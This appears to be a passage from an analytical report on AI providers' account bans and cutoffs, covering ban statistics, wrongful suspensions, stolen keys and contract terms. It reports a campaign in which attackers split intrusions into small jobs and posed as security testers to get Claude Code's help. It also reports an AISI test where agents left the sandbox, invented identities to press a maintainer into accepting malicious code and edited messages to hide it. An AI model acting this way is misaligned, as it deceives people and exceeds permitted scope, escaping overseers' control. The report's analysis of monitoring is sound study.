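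Even a low false positive rate per person can put an organisation at high risk of wrongful suspension. If a provider suspended a whole organisation whenever it flagged one member, a 0.5% rate would give a company with 70 employees about a 30% chance of being suspended by mistake, assuming the errors were independent. At 0.05%, the chance would be about 3%. A provider that wants to suspend organisations needs much stronger evidence than one flagged login, or its largest customers will be the most likely to lose access by mistake.

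### Anthropic's ban figures

None of these percentages is a measured rate. A provider could estimate its own rate by having people thoroughly investigate a random sample of its bans, and then publish the result. Anthropic publishes cruder figures, which are the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals in each half-year, starting with the 1.1 million accounts it banned in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

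| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

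The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold.

Anthropic's page gives no cause for the jump. The company changed how it describes the grounds for a ban before the jump, and the wording then stayed the same through it. In August, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. In January, Anthropic (2026) added its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. The 2025 figures are therefore hard to compare with each other, since the later total may include bans on grounds that the earlier one left out.

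More customers, a wave of automatically created accounts, or stricter detection would each produce more bans. Appeals offer a little evidence about the cause. Presumably nobody appeals a ban on a fake account that a script created and abandoned. If nearly all of the extra ten million bans had hit such accounts, appeals would have fallen to about 0.5% of bans, but they stayed at 3.5%. So either many of the newly banned accounts belonged to people who wanted them back, or the operators of fake accounts had begun to appeal in bulk.

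The higher overturn rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have made the same proportion of mistakes and become more willing to admit them, which would be an improvement.

### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

The 10.6% in the last row of the table would equal the error rate only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned and the reviewers always decided correctly.

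More than 96% of the bans in that period drew no appeal. If all of those were correct, and reviewers judged every appeal correctly, Anthropic made 42,000 mistaken bans, or 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between these figures, because an innocent person has more reason to appeal than a spammer who has many other accounts, but some innocent people give up or open an account with a competitor.

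Mass-created accounts distort the figures further. Someone who makes 10,000 accounts with a script adds 10,000 bans to the total, so people who lost a real account make up a smaller share of it. Suppose 9 million of the 11.4 million bans were of this kind and led to no appeals. The 398,000 appeals would then come from the other 2.4 million accounts, so about one real user in six would have appealed, and 1.8% of those users' bans would have been reversed.

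Reviewers also make mistakes. They may uphold the freelancer's ban because the questions still look like an attack, or restore a fraudster's account because he gives a convincing explanation. A provider could lower its overturn rate by telling reviewers to reject more appeals, but this would not make its bans more accurate.

The arithmetic has two smaller problems. Some reversals in one period may relate to bans from the period before. A provider may also discover its own mistake and restore the accounts without waiting for appeals, and the overturn rate may not include those accounts.

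None of this gives the false positive rate (*f* in the formula), the number an ordinary customer would most like to know. Calculating it requires the number of wrongful bans and the number of legitimate accounts, and Anthropic's figures include neither.

Other online platforms report much higher reversal rates. The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. In the blog post *DSA appeals*, Maynard calculates a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, using official data from the largest platforms. He calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to "a self-graded error rate".

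That reads too much into the number, for the same reasons that apply to Anthropic. The comparison also doesn't show that Anthropic is three or four times as accurate, because the EU figures mix decisions about single posts with decisions about whole accounts, and TikTok, Meta and Google dominate Maynard's data. A reviewer can reread a deleted post in a few seconds but needs far longer to reconsider a ban based on 300 conversations. Some platforms don't publish outcomes at all. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints in that half-year without saying how many it had upheld or rejected.

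Outside reviewers have trouble checking account suspensions too. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews users' disputes with platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers a year of disputes, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content the centre needed to judge the decision in the vast majority of suspension cases.

### Russian passports

In October 2026 a series of complaints raised the question of what counts as a mistaken ban. The first came from people in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), they began reporting bans on 1 October, and Anthropic's letters to them cited suspicious signals. One was Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex. Another had paid $200 a month for Claude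 for more than a year. If these people were using Claude from Russia, the bans followed Anthropic's published rules, even if the company had accepted their payments for a long time.

The complaints Meduza collected at the end of the month are harder to explain. They came from Russian citizens who said they lived in other countries and lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport to Persona. One lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Anthropic charged him for his subscription two days before banning him and did not explain the ban. People in Georgia and Armenia reported the same experience. According to the complaints, the bans affected Russians abroad without a residence permit in another country.

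One user could still export old chats but not send new messages, and appealed unsuccessfully to get the account back. The export access is consistent with Anthropic's policy. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can download their data, with restrictions after some violations.

Anthropic has confirmed that it checks some users' identities and restricts access by region. Its list of supported places includes nothing about nationality. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them on 29 October. The next day, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that no independently verified evidence showed that nationality alone had caused the bans, and that nobody had established whether the letter from Georgia was genuine.

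The passport may not be the cause, although the timing makes it look that way. Anthropic says it runs some of these checks on accounts it already suspects, so a user could fail for an earlier reason and see the result only after uploading the document. The complaints also leave out any Russians who passed the check. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Auckland might have broken the rule against creating accounts from an unsupported location, which Anthropic's help page used to list. Nobody has shown that this happened to the user in New Zealand.

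EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a user with a Chinese passport who passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, the day an updated policy on location and company ownership took effect. Other users passed with Chinese passports and kept their access. Their continued access is evidence against a blanket ban on Chinese citizens, though it doesn't rule out stricter treatment of Russians. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed as a result.

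The most useful evidence would come from comparing Russians abroad with people of other nationalities whose accounts had raised similar flags, which only Anthropic could do. If the Russians lost their accounts far more often, Anthropic was probably treating a Russian passport as proof of being in Russia, which would make the man in New Zealand a false positive under the published rules. But if Anthropic had secretly decided to exclude Russian citizens, the software would have worked as intended, and better detection would not help him.

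### OpenAI's wrongful suspensions

OpenAI wrongly suspended accounts in June 2026 and acknowledged the mistake on its status page. Pingoru, a company that tracks outages, keeps a copy of the updates in *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which gives a fuller log with times. The incident affected logins and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including its API and command-line version.

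| Time (UTC) | OpenAI's update |
|---|---|
| 5 June, 13:26 | Investigating a problem with several services |
| 14:20 | Has found the problem and is working on a fix |
| 15:19 | Some accounts were incorrectly suspended; restoring access |
| 16:09 | All services have fully recovered |
| 19:09 | Access restored; still repairing subscriptions and credits |
| 20:53 | All affected users should have received an email |
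| 21:19 | Finding additional affected users |
| 6 June, 06:16 | Incorrectly suspended users have their access back |

OpenAI took almost two hours to tell users that it had wrongly suspended accounts. Until then, users locked out of Codex could not tell from the updates whether OpenAI had a technical fault or had accused them of something. OpenAI declared the incident over after less than three hours, but then found more affected users and took nearly 17 hours in all to resolve it.

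The log also shows that the labels on a status page may not reflect account suspensions. At 15:19 OpenAI marked every affected service as operational, in the same update that acknowledged the suspensions. The services were running, and most customers could use them. But a deployer whose monitoring software checked only those labels would have found nothing wrong while its own agent was unable to log in.

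OpenAI was still fixing subscriptions and credits hours after first announcing that it was restoring access. In a separate error later that month, it wrongly cancelled a small number of users' subscriptions and took about ten hours to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) lists login, conversations and search among the affected services.

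OpenAI's updates on the June suspensions don't give a cause or the number of accounts involved. A faulty classifier, a bad batch of signals or an employee's mistake could have caused the suspensions, and each would need a different fix. Without the number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they affected a few dozen programmers or a large part of Codex's customers.

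## What cutoffs achieve against misuse and misbehaving agents

Customers might accept some mistaken bans if the correct ones prevented serious harm. The most detailed test so far is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. An agent running on Anthropic's hosted model carried out most of the campaign, and the company published an account of its response.

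### The 2025 espionage campaign

The attackers wrote a program that split each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and, at its peak, carried out several operations a second. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

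Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 from its sustained activity. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

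These attackers worked fast enough to steal a lot of data in ten days. In one case, Claude logged in to a victim's database with stolen credentials, copied the user accounts, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the data by its intelligence value. This took two to six hours, plus 5 to 20 minutes of a human operator's time. Even at six hours each time, an attacker whose account survived all ten days could in principle have done this 40 times. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began or how many thefts happened after it noticed the campaign, so outsiders can't work out how much of the damage the bans prevented.

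A ban could not recover the data the attackers had already taken or remove the access they appear to have passed to other teams for longer-term use. Those teams could log in through a hidden account without Claude. Only the victims could close such accounts, so Anthropic's warnings may have mattered more than its bans.

The case supports half of the argument for leaving this power with providers, because Anthropic could connect attacks on 30 organisations, each of which would have seen only the attack on itself. It doesn't support the other half, that a provider can stop an attack within minutes. The bans presumably delayed the group by forcing it to open new accounts or rebuild its program around another model. Anthropic can't tell how long the delay was, because it can see only the use of its own models.

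The filters on Anthropic's most capable models act faster than a ban because they block a request as it arrives. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the cyberattacks used Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months of that period and Anthropic selected notable cases instead of counting them all. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so Fable's strict filters may have pushed some attackers to other Claude models instead of stopping them.

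### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a breached network.

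These proportions suggest that the bans are timely, since an attacker who loses access while still writing malware may not have a victim yet, though any malware that already works will keep working. But the low figure for lateral movement has other possible explanations. Attackers may prefer to do that part by hand, or Anthropic may find it harder to detect. The bans themselves would also lower the figure, because when Anthropic closes an account at the malware stage, it can't observe what the owner would have done next.

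The trend over the year is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model had helped and how much harm could follow. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are doing more dangerous work inside live networks, citing growth in techniques that are only useful after a break-in, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

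Another problem is that the study includes only accounts with enough recorded activity to match against the catalogue. If Anthropic banned someone after one suspicious message, that account probably isn't included, so the study likely leaves out the fastest and most successful bans.

The study's most important limit is that it includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught. Catching 832 would be a success rate of 83% if 1,000 attackers used Claude that year, but only 4% if 20,000 did, and the study's figures could be the same either way. The study also cannot measure how much the cutoffs prevented, which depends on what the 832 would have done if they had kept their accounts and what they did after losing them. Some may have given up, while others may have switched to a different model within the hour.

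A provider could better estimate how many attackers it catches, and how far they get first, by hiring testers to pose as attackers and recording the results. Investigators could also take a sample of real breaches, find out which ones involved a hosted model, and check whether its provider had noticed.

### Attackers with other people's keys

Some attackers avoid bans by using API keys that belong to honest customers. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software searched public software packages for keys that developers had accidentally left in them, switched between the working ones and mixed its requests with the owners' normal traffic.

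Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, used one stolen key for about three weeks. In another of the group's attacks, the attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A provider that takes weeks to notice a stolen key is too slow to prevent an attack that fast, though cutting off the key may still protect later victims.

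Stolen keys also make it easy to punish the wrong person. Suppose the programmer at the holiday flats firm accidentally publishes its key, and a thief uses it to break into other companies. In the provider's records, the firm would appear to be the attacker. Banning the firm would end the thief's use of the key, but it would also stop the firm's refunds and lock out its staff. Revoking only that key would block the thief's use of it just as well, with much less disruption to the firm. The provider would also have to explain what had happened, or the programmer might publish the replacement key in the same place. Even then, the new key may be stolen too. In one scheme that Anthropic describes, malicious software stayed on victims' computers and sent their new credentials to the thieves after each reset.

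Other groups create many accounts. According to Anthropic figures reported by CyberScoop, the largest distillation campaign the company has measured was run by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who collected Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 850 exchanges a day per account, so closing one account would have cut the traffic by about 0.03%. To stop a campaign like this, a provider has to work out what the accounts have in common and close them together, which could also cut off honest customers who share one of those details.

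### What happened after bans on social platforms

Researchers have studied bans on social platforms more rigorously than bans by AI providers, because posts are public and people often keep the same username. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist forum r/CoonTown. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, used more than 100 million posts and comments to find out whether the abuse had stopped or only moved to other parts of Reddit. They listed hateful words typical of the two forums and compared the forums' users with similar users elsewhere on the site, before and after the ban.

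More users of the banned forums than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to saw no significant increase in hate speech. The ban worked for Reddit, but the study didn't follow the people who left the site.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) follows two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, from Reddit to their own websites. After the move, both became smaller and less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. A ban can therefore shrink a group while making its remaining members more toxic and radical.

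The largest of these studies covers Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 active users. After the removals, people who had followed the banned accounts also posted less misinformation, and many other spreaders of misinformation left Twitter voluntarily. McCabe and colleagues could not say how large the effect of the bans was, because the attack and its aftermath would also have changed what people posted during the same period.

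Not all of this applies to agents, because much of the effect on social platforms comes from the loss of an audience. Someone who spreads false stories needs followers, and a forum that moves to a new website has to persuade its members to come too. A person who uses an agent to write malware needs no audience and can switch to another model alone. The fall in misinformation among followers also has no obvious equivalent for agents, except perhaps where criminals share tools that depend on one provider.

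The finding that many people give up after a ban seems more likely to carry over, at least to casual offenders. Someone who tried out a scam one evening may not bother to open another account, but an espionage group with salaried staff almost certainly will. The Reddit studies also show why a provider's own records can't establish whether a cutoff stopped the misuse. Reddit's data alone would have shown that r/The_Donald's users had left, but not that some of them had become more extreme on another site. A provider that counts only what happens on its own servers will likewise miss attackers who move to an open-weight model.

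### Tumbler Ridge

A ban also doesn't stop a person from acting away from the computer. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company banned it after human review. In February 2026 the 18-year-old who had used the account carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. About two dozen others were injured.

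OpenAI had considered telling the police in June. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and that the company's leaders then decided against it.

The ban did not even keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users did not catch. The company found the account only after her name became public. For some or all of the time in between, OpenAI was unknowingly serving someone it had already judged too dangerous to keep as a customer.

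People who were at the school and victims' families have sued OpenAI, and the new complaints give a different account of its decision not to call the police. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police, and that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that department had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

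A California judge has ordered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). They should help outsiders judge whether the reviewers missed a clear warning or had only ambiguous material. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that a coroner's inquest will examine the part AI played, how the attacker got her weapons and what mental health care was available.

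Nobody knows whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the killings, but it would at least have alerted people who could visit the house. By banning the account instead, OpenAI notified only the attacker and could no longer see activity on the one account it knew to be worrying.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025. The change will probably catch more real threats, but also harm people who aren't planning anything. Suppose 100,000 users a year have conversations about violence that look alarming, and ten of them intend to act. Reporting everyone would send the police to 99,990 others, including novelists and people in distress who might then stop confiding in anyone. A mistaken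 referral can do more harm than a mistaken ban, so referrals call for stronger evidence and more careful review.

### When the agent misbehaves and its user is innocent

All these cases involve a person who meant to break the rules, but an agent can also cause trouble that its user never wanted. This happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in ten of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

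In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real harm.

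AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the providers' filters against cyber misuse were off so that AISI could measure what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team got an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But the agents' misconduct had begun on 25 July, and nobody had noticed for up to three days. AISI monitored its computer systems in general, and nobody was watching the test as it ran.

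A live monitor able to halt a run could have prevented most of this. The 19 actions came mainly from one long sequence by a single agent, so stopping that agent when it created its first fake identity would probably have prevented the pressure on the maintainer and many of the messages to strangers. It might also have stopped the problem from spreading to later agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the challenge and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Once those messages were online, halting the agent that wrote them would not have been enough, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

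Anthropic was badly placed to do this monitoring. It could have halted Mythos 5 at any step, but AISI had permission to test hacking, and almost everything its agents did would have looked like an attack. To tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, Anthropic would have needed a list of the machines in the simulated network. AISI had that information. Without halting the agents, it could have blocked all connections except those to the simulated network and to the sites the agents needed for downloading tools. AISI now plans to add network limits like these, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

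AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Adding them would be sensible, but they would be a weak substitute for network limits. AISI can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. An agent that believes the people it is deceiving are part of the test might not apply a rule about real people to them.

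An account ban would have been the wrong response because it would have cut off a legitimate tester and left the same model running for every other customer. When the fault lies in the model, the provider should halt the run, tell the deployer why and look for similar behaviour elsewhere. AISI saw no clear sign of such behaviour outside testing, but a business that gives its agents internet access and doesn't watch them could easily miss it.

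### What rule-breaking customers are worth

A provider also has a financial reason to hesitate before a justified ban. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that money may come from people whose only offence was using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't support, so the estimate is a poor measure of dangerous use.

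Providers have the least financial incentive to keep the accounts that are easiest to ban. A script that opens thousands of free accounts uses the provider's computing power and brings in no revenue, so closing them saves money. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how readily it would cut off a customer who spends $2 million a month. Providers also have an incentive to leave stolen keys active, because the attacker's usage is billed to the victim and the provider earns money from it unless it gives a refund.

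Providers also have reasons to ban paying customers who misuse their models. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge could cost OpenAI far more than it earns from any subscription, and a provider whose model helps with a major attack can expect attention from governments. These pressures are strongest when the misuse might become public, and weaker when a large customer quietly resells access or runs a profitable spam business. Anthropic could show whether money affects its decisions by publishing the usual time between the first confirmed violation and the ban, separately for its largest customers and everyone else.

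## What the terms of service allow

A provider doesn't need a court's permission for any of these cutoffs, because customers agree to them when they accept the terms of service. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one contract for businesses and another for individuals. Each contract requires the customer to follow a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the provider can revise.

### The contracts compared

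Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys and other business products, while its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover personal accounts. The table compares them with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. The date for Anthropic's business terms comes from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents. The table leaves out both companies' separate terms for UK consumers.

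| | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, consumer | OpenAI, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 June 2025 | May 2025 | 8 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Grounds for a cutoff | Reasonable belief in a violation, a risk to the service or a legal bar; higher costs; a supplier's cutoff; unpaid fees | A violation, a legal requirement, a security emergency or unpaid fees | Belief in a breach, or a legal requirement; any other reason, with a refund | A breach, a legal requirement, or possible harm to anyone |
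| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to give it in writing | Reasonable efforts to give it beforehand, unless urgent | None required | None promised |
| Time to correct a breach | 30 days before termination, none before suspension | 30 days before termination, none before suspension | None | None |
| Scope | Any part of the service, or all of it | One end user's account, or the service | Access and subscription | Access or the whole account |
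| Refunds | None promised | None unless the law requires it | None after a violation, otherwise for unused time | None unless the law requires it |
| Data | Anthropic destroys it on request | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days of termination | Anthropic may delete it | OpenAI may delete the account |
| Most the provider will pay | 12 months' fees, but nothing for a suspension | 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
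| Disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin | Arbitration | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration or small claims court |

The 30 days to correct a breach apply when a provider ends the contract. They give businesses limited protection, because either provider can suspend a customer first and neither agreement limits how long a suspension may last. A firm could spend six weeks offline while its contract remained in force.

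The two business contracts differ most on compensation. Suppose the holiday flats firm pays €300 a month for its agent, and a mistaken suspension in August costs it €20,000 in lost bookings. OpenAI's agreement excludes lost profits and caps other losses at the past year's payments, here €3,600, but neither limit applies if OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Anthropic's agreement excludes all liability for the consequences of a suspension. The firm could argue that this exclusion covers only suspensions based on a reasonable belief, but even if it won that argument, its compensation would be capped at €3,600.

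Individual subscribers have a similar argument about refunds. Anthropic can cut off a subscriber it merely believes broke the terms, but it withholds the refund only when it ends access "due to a violation". A wrongly banned subscriber therefore seems entitled to a refund for the unused days, perhaps $100 for half a month of a $200 plan, though Anthropic makes the first decision about whether there was a violation.

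A business that promised to spend a minimum amount with OpenAI can owe money after a cutoff. If it had committed to $120,000 over a year and had paid $30,000 when OpenAI ended the contract for a breach, it would immediately owe the remaining $90,000. Under its *Service Credit Terms*, OpenAI can also cancel a customer's prepaid balance along with the customer's access.

The dispute procedures take much longer than most cutoffs last. Anthropic's business customers must allow up to 45 days for an informal settlement before arbitration, and OpenAI's must allow 60. Belo and the users of Fable 5 regained access well within either period. Anthropic's terms still let businesses seek "equitable relief", which includes an emergency court order to restore access. A large company might find that worthwhile, but the flats firm would probably spend less by switching to another model.

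Google promised more warning in the terms that applied in 2025. Google Cloud's standard contract gave a business 24 hours to correct a policy violation before a suspension, though Google could act immediately to protect its systems or other customers. In its general terms for individuals, Google promised to give advance notice where reasonably possible, explain the reason for the action and let the user fix the problem, except in cases such as harm to others. AWS could suspend a customer as soon as it gave notice if the customer breached the agreement, or if the customer or an end user posed a security risk.

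A firm that buys Claude from AWS has to follow Anthropic's rules as well as AWS's, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to customers of cloud providers and resellers.

### How one user can cost a company its access

Anthropic may suspend a business if it reasonably believes that "Customer or any User" is breaking the rules, and the business's own customers count as users. If one guest tricks the flats firm's agent into writing malware, Anthropic may cut off the firm, its staff and every other guest. The contract doesn't require Anthropic to first act against the guest alone or ask the firm to deal with the problem.

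Under its agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend an offending end user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. But the customer also promises not to let end users break the rules, and OpenAI may suspend the whole service for a violation by the customer. It could therefore do this over an end user's violation without first seeking to suspend that user's account. OpenAI's promise to try to keep a suspension narrow applies only when it is responding to a security emergency.

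The Belo suspension helps show how far these clauses protect a company that did nothing wrong. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* notes that Anthropic's documents describe warnings in some cases but do not clearly promise one before every suspension. If Belo had the standard business contract, Anthropic had to make reasonable efforts to send written notice and to restore access once the problem was solved, but it owed Belo nothing for the lost time. That could have been about 480 hours of work if the roughly 60 employees affected each lost one eight-hour day.

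The contracts also impose duties on deployers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* holds whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for everything it does through tools, browsers and connected systems. A business must answer reasonable questions about its identity and its use of Claude, and promptly report a compromised account. It is responsible for all activity under its account, which on a literal reading includes whatever a thief does with a stolen key. If a third party sues Anthropic because the business or one of its users broke the usage policy, the business must pay for Anthropic's defence.

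Anthropic places extra duties on deployers for some uses. If the flats firm let an agent turn down applications from long-term tenants, a qualified person would have to review each rejection, and the firm would have to tell the applicant that it had used AI. Deployers must also ensure that machinery that could injure someone stops or holds a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, which should make a sudden cutoff much less dangerous in a factory. Anthropic has no matching rule for software, so the flats firm could run its invoice agent without checkpoints and still comply.

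### Cutoffs for business and political reasons

A provider can also use these contracts to cut off customers who pose no danger. Anthropic can end a business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can suspend a customer without waiting 30 days if serving that customer would materially raise its costs, or if it reasonably believes the customer is using Claude to build a competing product.

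In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding tool company, had to its Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of less than five days' notice and said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity. News reports had said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that computing power was scarce and that Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting customers. The OpenAI deal then fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude. This strongly suggests that Windsurf's likely owner mattered more to Anthropic than anything Windsurf had done.

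Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude around the end of July. It told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety is industry standard, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. The dispute was therefore about whether OpenAI had gone beyond the testing that both companies accepted.

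OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's wider ban covers any "competing product or service". Anthropic now sells products for design and computer security as well as a chatbot, so a start-up that builds a design tool on Claude could arguably be a competitor. Anthropic earns money from such start-ups, so it has a reason not to enforce the clause against all of them. But the contract would give little protection to one that became a serious rival.

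The rule on Chinese ownership has a political basis. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported countries such as China from using its services, wherever the companies operated. It argued that the Chinese authorities could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to help China's military or to train rival models. US export controls did not require a ban this broad.

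A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group could fairly object that it had not misused the service and couldn't change who owned it. The Alibaba campaign, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts, supports Anthropic's concern about rivals copying its models. It also suggests that companies willing to lie can get around the rule, so the rule most burdens those that declare their ownership honestly.

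The limits on outside agents in 2026 were mainly about price. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, while an API customer pays for each use, so running an agent all day on a subscription can cost the provider far more than the fee. On 9 January, Anthropic began blocking outside tools that posed as Claude Code, according to the timeline in *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes a February change that restricted using subscription logins with outside agents such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program.

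Anthropic started enforcing the limits against OpenClaw users in April. It said it had to manage capacity, according to the news site Guavy, and offered subscribers a one-time credit and discounts on extra usage. Guavy estimated that a heavy user's agent would now cost $1,000 to $5,000 a day. The change most affected developers who had built working products on the flat price. As of 5 April, Anthropic had told subscribers by email but had not published a post or an updated terms page.

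These developers had a weak case under the contract. Anthropic's consumer terms had already barred automated access without an API key unless Anthropic explicitly permitted it. Under the same terms, Anthropic can still enforce a rule after a delay. The current usage policy also forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, in the same list as stolen payment cards and attempts to evade a ban. Anthropic may therefore impose the same ban for breaking a pricing rule as for fraud.

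None of these commercial cases had the urgency that can justify a cutoff without notice. If Anthropic had given a month's warning, it would have lost some computing power or a competitive advantage but would have put nobody in danger.

### Rules that change

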